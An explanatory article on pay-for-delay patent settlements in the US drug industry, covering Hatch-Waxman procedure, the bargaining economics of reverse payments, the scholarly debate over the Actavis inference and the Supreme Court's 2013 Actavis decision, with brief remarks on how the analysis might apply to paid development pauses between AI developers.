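# Pay-for-Delay Patent Settlements and Paid Pauses Between AI Developers

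## Drug patents, generic challengers and the antitrust rules

A pay-for-delay settlement ends a patent lawsuit between two drugmakers. The brand, which makes the original patented drug, sues a generic challenger for infringement because the challenger wants to sell a copy before the patent expires. Under the settlement, the brand pays the challenger, and the challenger stays off the market for a time. Lawyers call this a reverse payment because settlement money normally goes to the party that sued, not the party that was accused. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Actavis, Inc.* (2013), held that such settlements can sometimes violate antitrust law, and observed that most if not all of them arise in the drug industry.

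The drug cases also show how US law treats a company that pays a rival to wait. One AI developer could conceivably make a similar deal, compensating another for stopping or slowing specified development (a paid pause). AI developers would usually have no patent suit to settle, so the drug cases apply only in part. How far they apply depends on the role the patent plays in a drug settlement.

### What a drug patent excludes

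A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited term, generally 20 years from the application. During that term, the owner can charge more than it could in a competitive market. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, in *In re Revlimid & Thalomid Purchaser Antitrust Litigation* (2026), explained that the prospect of monopoly profits is meant to encourage companies to undertake years of expensive research.

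The right covers only what the patent claims. A drug patent may claim the active ingredient, a particular formulation, or a method of using the drug. One drug may have several patents that expire at different times. A rival does not infringe a formulation patent if its tablet contains the same ingredient in a formulation outside the patent's claims.

A patent may also turn out to be invalid. Patent office examiners decide whether to grant it, mostly without hearing from competitors. A court that later sees the full evidence may find that the invention was not new or was obvious to people in the field, in which case the owner has no right to exclude anyone. Until a court rules, neither side can be sure who would win, so it is useful to consider patent strength, meaning the probability that the patent holder would win if both sides fought the lawsuit to the end.

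### How a generic reaches the market

The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 sets the procedure for these disputes. A company with a new drug must first show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), through long and costly trials, that the drug is safe and effective. It must also identify the patents that cover the drug, and the FDA lists them in the Orange Book.

A generic maker can skip the trials by filing an abbreviated application showing that its product has the same active ingredient as the brand's drug and is bioequivalent, meaning that the body absorbs it in the same way. For each listed patent, it must certify that the patent has expired, agree to wait until it does, or certify that the patent is invalid or that the generic would not infringe it. Lawyers call this last option a Paragraph IV certification, after its place in the statute, and it usually leads to a lawsuit.

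The challenger must notify the brand and the patent owner and give them its detailed legal and factual reasons. The brand then has 45 days to sue. If it does, the FDA generally cannot give the generic final approval until 30 months after the notice. The brand gets this stay by suing in time, without having to persuade a judge that it is likely to win. A ruling for the challenger within the 30 months ends the stay early. If the 30 months run out with no ruling, the FDA may approve the generic, and the challenger can launch "at risk", selling its product while the case continues.

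To encourage challenges, Congress gave a period of exclusivity to the first company to file a substantially complete application with a Paragraph IV certification. For 180 days, the FDA will not approve later challengers' abbreviated applications. The FDA's draft guidance *180-Day Exclusivity* (2017) explains that companies filing on the same first day share this exclusivity. The period can be worth several hundred million dollars, according to an estimate by the legal scholar Scott Hemphill that the Supreme Court cited. During this period, the brand can still sell an authorized generic, which is its own drug under a generic label or a version made under its licence.

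The 180 days begin when a first applicant starts selling, so a first applicant that delays its launch also delays later applicants. Congress partly addressed this in 2003 with forfeiture rules. Under *New drugs*, a section of the U.S. Code, a first applicant loses its exclusivity if it withdraws its application, drops its challenge to the patents, or fails to get tentative approval within 30 months (with an exception where the FDA's requirements have changed). It also loses exclusivity once all the relevant patents have expired.

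The other two grounds for forfeiture matter more for settlements. One is failure to market the drug, and its deadline is the later of two dates:

- The earlier of 75 days after the first applicant's approval takes effect and 30 months after it applied.
- 75 days after the patents at issue have fallen away, whether through a final court decision of invalidity or non-infringement, a court-approved settlement containing such a finding, or the brand's withdrawal of the patents from the list.

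Because the later date governs, a first challenger that settles and agrees to wait can usually keep its exclusivity. Under this rule, it loses exclusivity only if the patents are defeated, most likely by another challenger that has tentative approval and wins its own case. That other challenger has less reason to fight because it gets no exclusivity of its own. If every first applicant forfeits its exclusivity, no later applicant receives it.

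The remaining ground applies to a first applicant that has made an unlawful agreement with the brand, the patent owner or another generic applicant. It could apply to pay-for-delay deals, but its conditions are demanding. The complaint must come from the Attorney General or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, and there must be a final decision, with ordinary appeals exhausted, that the agreement broke antitrust law. A successful private lawsuit over the same agreement, such as one brought by a hospital, does not trigger the rule. As of 2017 the FDA had never applied it, according to BioPharm International's *FDA Clarifies How It Handles 180-Day Exclusivity*.

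Since January 2004, Congress has also required brands and generic applicants to file certain agreements, including patent settlements, with the FTC and the Department of Justice within 10 business days of signing. The penalty for not filing was at first up to $11,000 a day, as Law Journal Newsletters (2004) reported. In 2018 Congress extended the duty to biologic drugs and their close copies, biosimilars. It also required companies to file any further agreement they make within 30 days of a reportable one, which makes it harder to hide a payment in a side deal. The FTC's *Overview of Agreements Filed in FY 2021* counts 199 final settlements that year, up from 14 in fiscal 2004. About half of the 199 involved a first filer that might still have qualified for the 180 days of exclusivity.

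### Why the challenger has little to lose

In an ordinary patent case, the accused company has already been selling the disputed product and may owe damages on those sales. If the patent holder demands $100 million in damages, the defendant might pay $40 million to settle.

In a Paragraph IV case, filing the certification counts as infringement under the statute, so the brand can sue before the generic maker has sold anything. Without sales there are generally no damages, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *US Supreme Court Rules That Reverse Payments in Hatch-Waxman Litigation*. The challenger risks its legal fees, the cost of preparing its application, and the profits it hoped to make. A challenger that launches at risk, selling before the patent dispute is resolved, may owe a great deal if it loses. But none of the 199 settlements in the FTC's 2021 count came after an at-risk launch.

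The brand, by contrast, would lose its monopoly early if the court ruled against it. It also has no damages claim to give up in a settlement. Together, these facts help explain why the plaintiff may pay the defendant.

### What generic entry does to prices

Generic makers do not have to recover the cost of discovering the drug or running the original trials. Their products are close substitutes for the brand's drug and for each other, so they compete mainly on price. Generics made up an estimated 91% of prescriptions filled in the US in 2022.

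Drug prices can fall steeply when generics arrive. In *Estimating Cost Savings from New Generic Drug Approvals in 2023*, an FDA report, Tavasoli Hozouri, Conrad and colleagues (2025) tracked average prices across brand and generic versions. The average price of the schizophrenia drug Latuda fell from $43 a tablet to $0.80 within a year of the 2023 approvals. Across all the generics approved that year, they estimated savings of $18.6 billion over twelve months.

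Drug prices fall further when more generic sellers compete. ASPE's *Analysis of New Generic Markets* (2025), from the policy office of the US health department, used Medicare data on drugs that first faced generics between 2007 and 2019. Prices were about 20% below the brand's earlier price with around three competitors, and 70% to 80% below it with ten or more, three years after the first entry. An earlier FDA study, Conrad and Lutter's *Generic Competition and Drug Prices* (2019), found larger reductions of 39% with a single generic and more than 95% with six or more, as FDAnews reported in *FDA Flags Link Between Generic Competition and Lower Drug Prices*.

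The two studies use different price data, which probably explains some of the gap. Medicare's figures leave out the rebates that brands pay to insurers, so they somewhat overstate both the brand price and the fall from it. Both studies still find that later entrants lower prices further, so a delay that holds back several generics costs buyers more than a delay of only one would.

Not every drug follows the pattern. The price of the cancer drug Revlimid fell only from $891 to $800 a capsule in the year after its 2023 approvals, according to Tavasoli Hozouri and colleagues. Hospitals and insurers allege that its maker's patent settlements let the generic companies share the market at high prices.

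### Section 1 and the two ways of judging an agreement

The main US rule on agreements between companies is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only when two or more independent parties have made an agreement. A bakery can stop making wedding cakes because they lose money without violating Section 1, but it may well violate the law if it stops because a rival bakery paid it to.

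Almost any contract restrains trade in some sense, because flour promised to one bakery is not available to another. Courts therefore read Section 1 as banning only unreasonable restraints, and they have two main ways of deciding which restraints are unreasonable.

Some agreements are per se illegal, meaning that a court condemns them by their type without studying their effects. If two competing filling stations agree on a price per gallon, for example, they cannot defend themselves by proving that the price was fair or that drivers could easily have gone elsewhere. Agreements between competitors to divide up territories are usually per se illegal too. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), the Supreme Court held such an agreement "unlawful on its face".

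Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. Suppose a bicycle maker agrees to supply only one shop in a town. Buyers lose some choice, but the shop may find it worthwhile to train mechanics and keep demonstration models. A challenger must first show that the agreement harms competition, often by showing that the companies have market power, the ability to hold prices above the competitive level. The companies can respond by showing that it also benefits competition. The challenger may reply that a less restrictive agreement could have achieved the same benefits, and if that doesn't settle the matter, the court weighs the harm against the benefits. This process requires experts and documents, and often takes years. Courts sometimes use a shortened version, the "quick look", in which they presume harm and the defendants must justify the agreement from the start.

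The choice of test for an agreement between competitors often depends on whether the restraint is naked or ancillary. A naked restraint only limits competition. If two snow-clearing firms agree to split a town between them and do nothing else together, customers get nothing in return. An ancillary restraint is reasonably needed for a legitimate joint project. A barber who sells her shop may promise not to open another on the same street for two years, because nobody would pay full price for customers she could win back the next week. The promise can't be broader than the sale reasonably requires, so a ban on cutting hair anywhere in the state would be hard to defend.

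Courts generally reserve per se condemnation for naked restraints between competitors and judge ancillary restraints under the rule of reason. Reverse payments are hard to classify this way. Paying a competitor to stay out of the market resembles dividing the market, but the company that pays also claims a legal right to exclude that competitor, and the agreement settles a real lawsuit over that right. In Actavis, the Supreme Court chose the rule of reason.

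### Who can sue

The Department of Justice enforces the Sherman Act. It can prosecute violations as crimes, but in practice it does so only in clear cases such as price fixing. The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair methods of competition, including anything that would violate the Sherman Act. It usually seeks an order to stop the conduct.

State attorneys general can sue too. According to Law360's *AGs Seek Final OK For $29.6M Glenmark Price-Fixing Deal*, 48 states and territories asked a federal judge in October 2026 to approve a settlement with the drugmaker Glenmark. They had accused it of conspiring to inflate prices and divide up markets for generic drugs.

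Private buyers bring many of the cases over drug settlements. A plaintiff who proves an injury from an antitrust violation recovers treble damages, which are three times the actual loss, plus legal fees. A drug wholesaler that paid an extra $2 million because generic entry was delayed could recover $6 million in damages. Federal law generally reserves these damages for those who bought directly from the violator, so insurers and others further down the supply chain often rely on state antitrust laws. The plaintiffs in the Revlimid case invoked both federal and state law.

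## Why paying a challenger to wait is profitable

A brand-name drug company usually earns more as the only seller than it and a generic company would earn together if they competed. Keeping the generic out therefore leaves the two companies more profit to share, at the expense of buyers, who keep paying the higher price. In *Antitrust Limits to Patent Settlements*, Shapiro (2001) showed that two companies free to settle on any terms would choose terms that preserve the monopoly, even if the patent were very weak.

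### The bargain in numbers

Suppose a drug patent has 10 years left and its strength is 0.5, so the brand has an even chance of winning in court. The brand makes $100 million a year while it sells alone. After the generic enters, the brand makes $40 million a year and the generic makes $20 million. Assume for now that the court rules at once, litigation costs nothing, and both companies agree on the odds. Assume also that they are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about average profit.

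If the brand and the generic fight the case to the end, the brand is equally likely to earn $1,000 million or $400 million over the ten years, an average of $700 million. The generic is equally likely to earn $200 million or nothing, an average of $100 million. Buyers get either ten years of competition or none, an average of five.

Suppose the companies settle without payment and bargain only over the generic's entry date. Each year of delay earns the brand an extra $60 million and costs the generic $20 million. The brand needs at least five years alone to match the $700 million it expects from litigation, and the generic needs at least five years of sales to match its $100 million. Both will therefore accept only entry after five years, and buyers again get five years of competition.

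A payment makes a much later entry date possible. If the generic stays out for all ten years, joint profit rises from $800 million to $1,000 million. The brand earns $300 million more than it expected from litigation, and the generic gives up the $100 million it expected. Any payment between $100 million and $300 million therefore leaves both companies better off, while buyers lose the five years of competition they could have expected.

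| Outcome ($ million) | Brand | Generic | Together | Years of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litigation, on average | 700 | 100 | 800 | 5 |
| Entry after 5 years, no payment | 700 | 100 | 800 | 5 |
| No entry for 10 years, payment of 200 | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 0 |

A payment of $200 million lets the generic company earn as much by selling nothing as it would have earned by winning the case. Each extra year of delay adds $40 million to the companies' joint profit, so unless antitrust law deters them, they have no reason to end the delay before the patent expires.

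A weaker patent leads to a larger payment. If the brand had a 90% chance of winning, the generic would expect $20 million from litigation, and the brand would pay at most $60 million to keep it out for the full term. If the brand's chance were 10%, the generic would want at least $180 million, and the brand would pay up to $540 million.

The bargain depends on the challenger's entry reducing the two companies' combined profit. Hemphill (2006), in *Paying for Delay*, points out that entry doesn't always do this. An entrant with lower costs, or with access to customers the incumbent can't reach, may raise combined profit, in which case the companies do better by agreeing on a licence. A generic sells nearly the same product to the same patients, so its entry sharply reduces combined profit.

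Hemphill uses the blood thinner Plavix to show how large the gain can be. He supposes that its maker would earn $10 billion over the patent's remaining life without generic entry, but that it and the generic company would earn only about $1 billion each if the patent were struck down, which he gives a 25% chance. A deal to prevent entry would then raise the two companies' combined expected profit by $2 billion. If they split that gain equally, the brand company would pay the generic company $1.25 billion, more than the $1 billion the generic company would earn by winning.

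An actual settlement over the ulcer drug Zantac followed the same pattern. In 1995 its maker, Glaxo, settled with a generic challenger just before trial. The challenger accepted that the patents were valid and agreed not to sell a competing drug. Glaxo didn't disclose what it paid, but Hemphill infers from FTC data that the payment was probably more than $100 million. Glaxo's market value rose by almost £2 billion immediately after the settlement.

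### What buyers were entitled to

The brand can object that buyers have lost nothing, because a deal that keeps the generic off the market for ten years gives the brand no more than the full term of its ten-year patent. The dissenting justices in Actavis took roughly this view.

Shapiro answers that a patent gives its owner a right to sue, and the owner may lose. He calls it a "partial or probabilistic property right". The owner of a patent with an even chance of surviving a lawsuit therefore has no claim to the profits that a patent certain to survive would bring. In the published version of the paper, Shapiro (2003) proposes that no settlement should leave buyers worse off than they could expect to be if the lawsuit went on. In the example, the generic would have to enter within five years. If the court took two years to rule and the generic waited for the ruling, the limit would be six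 years, because the generic would start two years late even if it won.

Hemphill doubts that patent law in general entitles buyers to the average result of a lawsuit, because many ordinary settlements would fail that test. For example, a patent holder may forgive the damages it claims from an accused infringer who agrees to leave the market, and buyers then lose the chance that the infringer would have won. He argues instead that Congress chose to have drug patents tested when it rewarded challengers in the Hatch-Waxman Act, and that paying a challenger to stop defeats that choice. Someone who rejects both this argument and the general entitlement can accept the arithmetic above and still see no harm in the deal.

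### Inferring delay from the size of the payment

To apply Shapiro's test directly, a court would have to estimate the patent's strength, which nobody can observe. The court can use the size of the payment instead.

Suppose each side would spend $10 million on litigation. The lawsuit is now worth $690 million to the brand and $90 million to the generic. Without a payment, the brand would accept any entry date from about 4.8 years on, and the generic would accept any date up to 5.5 years. Some settlements in that range, such as entry after 4.9 years, are better than litigation for both companies and for buyers.

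To see what a payment does, let *p* be patent strength, *E* the number of years before the generic enters, and *X* the payment in millions of dollars. The brand earns 400 + 60*E* − *X* if it settles. If it litigates, it expects 400 + 600*p* − 10. It will settle only if

*E* ≥ 10*p* + (*X* − 10)/60.

The term 10*p* is the average entry date under litigation. If the payment is more than the $10 million the brand saves in legal costs, the brand will insist on entry later than that average. This holds for any value of *p*, so a court doesn't need to know how strong the patent was. The formula also gives a minimum for the delay. For instance, a payment of $130 million would imply entry at least two years later than the litigation average.

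In *Activating Actavis* (2013), Edlin, Hemphill and colleagues turned this reasoning into a proposed test for courts. They later named it the "Actavis inference" because they found the same logic in the Supreme Court's opinion. A plaintiff would show that the generic agreed to stay out of the market for a time and that the brand paid more than the litigation costs it saved by settling plus the fair value of anything the generic supplied in return. The defendants could then try to explain the payment.

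The threshold is low compared with the sums at stake. Edlin, Hemphill and colleagues (2015), in *The Actavis Inference*, cite estimates of litigation costs from $1.5 million per side to $10 million per suit. If the brand pays in something other than cash, they measure the payment by what the brand gives up. Suppose the brand licenses a second drug to the generic for $100 million in royalties when another company would have paid $150 million. The brand has then paid the generic $50 million, even if the generic makes only $25 million from the licence.

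A settlement with a small payment can still harm buyers. With a payment of exactly $10 million, the brand in the example would accept entry after five years and the generic would accept waiting up to six. If they agree on the midpoint, buyers lose half a year of competition compared with litigation. Edlin and colleagues therefore argue that plaintiffs should also be allowed to prove delay with other evidence, such as company documents.

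### When a large payment might not mean delay

In a reply with the same main title, *Activating Actavis*, Harris, Murphy and colleagues (2014) argued that the inference holds only under special assumptions. Both sides had professional interests in the subject. Hemphill and Shapiro have disclosed consulting work in reverse-payment cases, and Harris and his coauthors all held positions at economic consulting firms.

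Their main objection is that the brand may be risk averse, preferring a certain sum to a gamble with the same average. This might be true of a company that gets most of its profit from one drug, or of managers whose own wealth is tied to the company. Suppose the brand in the example would be as happy with a certain $660 million as with a lawsuit worth $690 million on average. It would then pay up to $40 million, four times its saved legal costs, and still accept entry within five years. In their example, a brand with 100 months of patent left and a 70% chance of winning agrees to entry after 60 months, although litigation would delay entry by 70 months on average.

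Shapiro had already conceded that a payment might not imply delay if the companies were risk-averse, though he thought risk neutrality a reasonable assumption for large listed companies. Edlin, Hemphill and colleagues replied more fully in *Actavis and Error Costs* (2014), arguing that companies in this situation usually don't need the payment to settle. The risk-averse brand in the example would accept entry after about 4.3 years without paying anything, and the generic would accept any date up to 5.5 years. They could still settle within that range if large payments were banned.

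Edlin and colleagues also doubted that companies free to make large payments would choose an early entry date. Suppose the two have agreed that the generic will enter after 4.9 years and receive $30 million from the brand. Another year of delay is worth $60 million to the brand and costs the generic $20 million. If the brand pays $40 million more for that year, each company is $20 million better off. They can repeat this step until the patent expires. Edlin and colleagues call this path the "Ray of Delay". Harris and colleagues show that a risk-averse brand could accept a deal that helps buyers, but they don't show why the companies would stop at that deal instead of agreeing to a longer delay for a larger payment.

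Another objection is that the two sides may need a payment to settle when the generic overrates its chances. Suppose the generic believes it has an 80% chance of winning when the true figure is 50%. It values the lawsuit at $150 million and, without a payment, insists on entry within 2.5 years. The brand won't accept entry before 4.8 years, so they can't settle. The smallest payment that would let them settle is $70 million, with entry after six years, but buyers would have done better if the case had gone to court.

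Over-optimism helps the objectors only if the brand is also risk averse. Harris and colleagues combine the two in a second version of their 100-month example. The brand won't accept entry before 60 months, and the over-optimistic generic won't wait beyond 55. With a large enough payment, they can agree on 65 months, five months earlier than the average under litigation. Edlin and colleagues partly concede this case, writing that if courts accept risk aversion as a defence at all, companies that could prove these facts would have a convincing justification. But a court would have to reconstruct what each company believed years earlier and decide whose belief was reasonable. These companies, too, would earn more by choosing a later date.

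A generic that is short of cash poses a similar problem. In Marc Schildkraut's example, which Harris and colleagues cite, such a generic cares little about profits several years away. It may prefer to gamble on an early court victory, and only cash will persuade it to settle. But the generic's finances don't appear in the formula above, which describes the brand's decision. A risk-neutral brand that judges its own chances correctly will still pay more than its saved costs only in exchange for later entry. The generic's need for cash explains why the companies had to use a payment, but it doesn't show that buyers were better off.

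A payment could also be necessary for a settlement if the companies know different things about the market. Harris and colleagues credit Bigelow and Willig (2004) with working out this case in *Antitrust Policy toward Agreements that Settle Patent Litigation*. Suppose the generic suspects that the brand will soon move its patients to a newer drug. A promise of entry in five years may then be worth very little to the generic, while cash keeps its value. But if the generic is right, the promised entry is worth little to buyers as well. Edlin and colleagues (2015) report that some settlements set the entry date for about the time when the brand's efforts to switch patients would have left almost no market for the generic. Their 2014 reply did not separately address unequal information or cash-poor generics.

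Bigelow and Willig also considered a third company launching a different drug for the same condition. Suppose the new drug will arrive after five years, and generic entry would then cost the brand only $20 million a year instead of $60 million. The brand would now pay $50 million and still accept entry after four years, a year earlier than the average under litigation. Harris and colleagues define a settlement as procompetitive if entry comes earlier than litigation would have given on average, so they would count this one as good for buyers. It could still fail Shapiro's test. If generic competition is also worth three times as much to buyers before the new drug arrives, the settlement gives them 20% less than litigation would have, because it leaves only one year of generic competition before then.

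The remaining objections are that the brand may be risk averse, or that it may underrate its own patent and so pay too much for the entry date it gets. Defendants should therefore be allowed to rebut the inference, as Edlin and colleagues accept. But the inference should stay, because without it a plaintiff would have to prove how strong the patent was, which usually means holding the patent trial that the settlement avoided.

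### Why other challengers must stay out

The example so far has only one challenger. If others could bring the same lawsuit, each might demand at least the $100 million it could expect from litigation. Paying three of them would take the entire $300 million that defending the monopoly is worth, and if there were a fourth, the brand would do better to go to court. An AI developer that paid one rival to pause would face the same problem if other rivals kept developing.

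Payments can also attract new challengers. Rasmusen (1988), in *Entry for Buyout*, showed that the prospect of a buyout can make it profitable to enter a market that would otherwise be unprofitable. Building spare capacity to deter entrants can even backfire on the incumbent. But Rasmusen also found that having several potential entrants can discourage entry for buyout. An incumbent has little reason to buy out one entrant if another will take its place, so an entrant can't count on being bought.

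Chiou and Schmidtke (2010) found that a patent holder can be better off under a law that limits what it can pay challengers to settle. In their model, challengers spend money on entry before the patent dispute begins, and a stricter limit deters them from entering.

Hemphill explains that several features of the drug industry keep the number of challengers small. A generic maker must spend around $1 million to prove bioequivalence and be ready to see a lawsuit through. Companies differ in how quickly they can do this and in how they rate their chances. The FDA did not issue guidelines on several challengers filing on the same day until 2003, 19 years after the Hatch-Waxman Act.

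Only the first challenger can earn the 180-day exclusivity. Hemphill calculates that exclusivity on a drug with $300 million in annual sales can justify a challenge with a 20% chance of success. For a drug with $6 billion in sales, a 1% chance is enough. Later challengers are also usually further behind in the approval process. By paying the first challenger, the brand-name company removes the opponent with the most to gain and often the one closest to entering the market.

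Courts have sometimes missed this. Hemphill shows that other challengers could not have won the exclusivity after the settlement over the cancer drug tamoxifen. Yet in a 2006 ruling, a federal appeals court reasoned that the settlement had opened the patent to other challengers, who might hope to win the exclusivity themselves.

A settlement that postpones the first challenger's launch can also delay approval of later challengers' drugs, which must wait for the first challenger's 180 days of exclusivity to run out. Hemphill calls this the approval bottleneck. A later challenger can clear it by winning its own case, but the brand-name company may decline to sue, which makes a ruling hard to get.

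Hemphill warns against relying too much on the bottleneck to explain these deals. He writes that for applications filed after December 2003, a settlement with the first challenger generally can't delay later approvals for long, because of the forfeiture rules. Edlin and colleagues (2015) describe the protection as stronger, effectively protecting even a very weak patent until 180 days after the agreed entry date. They overstate the protection, because a later challenger may still fight and win. But paying the first challenger can be worthwhile even if it doesn't block later ones completely.

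Most brands face other generics behind the first. Edlin and colleagues examined seven drugs in litigation over non-cash payments and found that five had further generics waiting to enter. In *Actavis and Multiple ANDA Entrants* (2014), Kobayashi, Wright and colleagues objected that the models supporting the inference assumed only one generic entrant.

Edlin and colleagues answered with models in which other generics enter 180 days after the first if a court invalidates the patent. Prices drop further with each new seller, so the brand has more to lose in court and more reason to pay. A payment larger than the brand's saved litigation costs still shortens the expected period of competition among several generics. They found a theoretical exception in which buyers do better under a settlement than under litigation. It requires that the brand has no bargaining power, that it keeps nearly the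 whole market while it faces one generic, and that sales don't grow when more generics arrive.

They also cite a case in Kobayashi and colleagues' own analysis in which a settlement lets in only one generic until the patent expires. In that case, every settlement the companies could agree on, including those without a payment, left buyers worse off than litigation would have, because a court ruling that the patent is invalid opens the market to every generic.

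## What the Supreme Court decided in FTC v. Actavis

Before 2013, a drug company accused of paying for delay could defeat the lawsuit in much of the US by pointing to its patent. The Supreme Court ended that defence in a case about AndroGel, a testosterone gel. It voted five to three, with Justice Samuel Alito not taking part, to let the FTC try to prove that the AndroGel settlement was illegal.

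### The AndroGel settlement

Solvay Pharmaceuticals won FDA approval for AndroGel in 2000 and obtained a patent on it in 2003. The drug's US sales from 2000 to 2007 exceeded $1.8 billion, according to the trial judge, Thrash (2018), in *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Actavis, Inc.*

Two generic drug companies challenged the patent in May 2003. Actavis, then called Watson, filed first, followed by Paddock Laboratories. A third company, Par Pharmaceutical, agreed to pay part of Paddock's legal costs in return for a share of its profits. Solvay sued Actavis and Paddock that August.

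By early 2006 the 30-month stay had run out and the FDA had approved Actavis's gel. Actavis forecast that it would be selling it by January 2007, at a price 75% below AndroGel's. But in September 2006, before the judge had ruled on the patent, the companies settled. Actavis agreed not to sell its gel until August 31, 2015, which was 65 months before the patent expired, unless another company launched a generic sooner. Par and Paddock made similar promises.

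On the same day, Solvay signed business deals with all three:

| Company | Payment from Solvay | Service promised |
|---|---|---|
| Actavis | An estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years | Promoting AndroGel to urologists |
| Par | $60 million in total | Promoting AndroGel to primary care doctors |
| Paddock | $12 million in total | Acting as a backup manufacturer |

Together the payments come to between $243 million and $342 million. The companies described them as compensation for the services. The FTC argued that the services had little value and that Solvay was paying its challengers not to compete. It sued in January 2009 but lost in the trial court and again on appeal.

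### Three rules in the lower courts

Federal appeals courts disagreed about such deals. The Eleventh Circuit, which heard the AndroGel appeal, used the "scope of the patent" test, which shields a settlement from antitrust law if it excludes no more competition than the patent could if it were valid. A settlement would fail if, for example, it kept the generic out after the patent expired or barred products that clearly didn't infringe. The court made exceptions for sham lawsuits and patents obtained by fraud. The AndroGel deal passed because it let the generics in before the patent expired.

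Judge Carnes (2012), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Watson Pharmaceuticals, Inc.*, began with the risks of drug research, in which only one in 5,000 tested medicines succeeds. His court accepted that antitrust law typically forbids a company to pay a potential competitor to stay out of a market, but held that a patent changes this. That reasoning would not protect an AI developer that paid a rival to stay out of a market without having a patent claim against that rival.

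The FTC had argued that Solvay would probably have lost the patent case, so its patent had no real power to exclude anyone. The appeals court looked only at the patent's potential to exclude rivals at the time of the settlement, according to the patent lawyer Kevin Noonan, writing on the day of the Supreme Court's ruling. The appeals court also worried that any other approach would force an antitrust judge to try the patent case the companies had just settled.

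The Third Circuit took nearly the opposite view in 2012, in a case about K-Dur, a potassium supplement made by Schering-Plough. It treated any payment to a challenger who agrees to delay entry as initial proof of an unreasonable restraint. According to Justia's *In Re: K-Dur Antitrust Litigation* (2012), the companies could rebut that proof by showing that the payment was for something other than delay or that it brought some benefit to competition. The Eleventh Circuit had upheld the same K-Dur settlements in 2005.

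The harshest rule came from the Sixth Circuit's *In re Cardizem CD Antitrust Litigation* (2003). Hoechst Marion Roussel, which made the heart drug Cardizem CD, had agreed to pay the first generic challenger, Andrx, $40 million a year to keep Andrx's generic off the market even after the FDA approved it. The payment didn't settle their patent lawsuit, which continued. Andrx also promised not to give up its 180-day exclusivity, which held back other generics. The court called the deal an agreement between competitors to divide a market and held it per se illegal.

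That ruling may not have conflicted with the Eleventh Circuit's as sharply as it seems. In a brief to the Supreme Court about Cardizem, the Justice Department pointed out that courts had read the agreement as also barring products that didn't infringe the patent. On that reading, the agreement would have failed the scope test too. The department argued that reverse payments should not be per se illegal.

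### Why the patent did not settle the question

Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the Supreme Court majority, was willing to assume that the AndroGel deal stayed within the limits of Solvay's patent. But the lawsuit had put in doubt whether the patent was valid and whether it had been infringed, and the settlement ended the case before a court could decide either question. Breyer concluded that judges must consider antitrust policy as well as patent policy.

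He relied on earlier cases in which the Court had found patent settlements illegal. In *United States v. Singer Mfg. Co.* (1963), three sewing machine companies settled their patent disputes by giving the broadest patent claims to the company best able to enforce them against other competitors. The Court ruled the arrangement illegal without asking whether patent law would have let the companies do this if all three patents had been valid.

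Breyer did not object to ordinary settlements, in which a party with a claim for damages accepts less than it asked for. The generic companies had no claim for damages against Solvay, yet they received millions of dollars and stayed out of its market.

### Breyer's five reasons

The Eleventh Circuit had given weight to the public interest in settling expensive lawsuits. Breyer agreed that settlements are valuable but gave five reasons for letting the FTC's case proceed.

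Breyer's first reason was that the payment could do real harm to competition. As in the bargaining example, the two companies share monopoly profits. If the brand had lost in court, buyers would have kept most of that money. Breyer noted that some brands seem to have paid challengers more than the challengers could have earned by winning. A group of 118 professors estimated that Solvay had done so.

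Breyer thought that paying the first challenger could protect the brand without attracting many more challengers. Later challengers can't earn the 180-day exclusivity and, if the brand sues them, must wait out their own stay of about 30 months.

The second reason was that the harm will sometimes be unjustified. A payment may be innocent if it roughly equals the legal costs the settlement saves, or if it is a fair price for services such as distributing the drug. But the companies must show this in the antitrust case, and a judge shouldn't dismiss the case just because such an explanation is possible.

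Third, Breyer thought a company making such a payment probably has the market power to cause the harm. An important patent helps provide that power, and a company that couldn't charge more than the competitive price would have little reason to pay large sums to keep a rival away.

Fourth, Breyer addressed the Eleventh Circuit's fear that an antitrust trial would also require trying the patent case. He wrote that courts can normally judge the payment without deciding whether the patent is valid, because a large, unexplained payment suggests that the brand-name company has serious doubts about its patent.

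Finally, the companies can still settle by agreeing on early entry without a payment. If they prefer to include a payment, a court should ask why. If the main reason is to keep and share monopoly profits, Breyer wrote, antitrust law will probably forbid the deal unless the companies have another justification.

### What makes a payment large and unjustified

Breyer saw the danger in reverse payments that are "large and unjustified", but he didn't set a dollar threshold. The likelihood of harm depends on the payment's size, how it compares with the brand's expected litigation costs, whether it pays for other services the generic provides, and whether the companies have any other convincing justification.

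Suppose a brand-name drug maker pays a generic maker $30 million, nominally for marketing, and avoids $8 million in legal costs by settling. If the marketing is worth $25 million, it and the saved legal costs account for the whole payment, but if it is worth only $3 million, $19 million remains unexplained.

The AndroGel payments were large compared with legal costs. Even if Solvay had spent $10 million, a high estimate, on each of its two lawsuits, the payments would have been at least 12 times the combined cost. Whether they were justified therefore depended mostly on what the promotion and backup manufacturing were worth.

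Breyer called the size of an unexplained payment a "workable surrogate" for the patent's weakness, but he recognised that the owner of a strong patent might also make a large payment. If a patent is worth $10 billion and has a 5% chance of failing, its owner faces an average loss of $500 million and might pay $200 million to avoid the risk.

For such a patent, Breyer argued instead that preventing the risk of competition is itself the harm that concerns antitrust law, even if the risk is small. The decision depends more on this argument than on the surrogate, because the argument applies to strong patents as well as weak ones.

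### What the Court refused to do

The FTC had asked the Court to presume that reverse payments are illegal and to review them under the "quick look" approach. Justice Breyer, writing for the Court, refused. The Court allows a quick look only when someone with a basic understanding of economics could see that an arrangement would harm customers. Breyer thought reverse payments varied too much for this, and that their effects might also differ between industries. The FTC would therefore have to prove its case under the rule of reason.

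Breyer also wrote that the FTC didn't have to prove every possible point, show that the patent was invalid, or answer every theory that might favour the companies. The amount of proof could vary with the circumstances, and he left trial judges to work out the details. The Court did not decide whether the AndroGel settlement was legal.

### The case for the dissent

Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas, argued in dissent that a patent is an exception to antitrust law. He reasoned that a patent exists to let its owner exclude competitors, so a court should ask only whether the settlement gave Solvay more monopoly power than its patent already did. Solvay had paid its competitors to respect the patent for part of its term. Roberts would have made exceptions only for sham lawsuits and patents obtained by fraud, and the FTC alleged neither.

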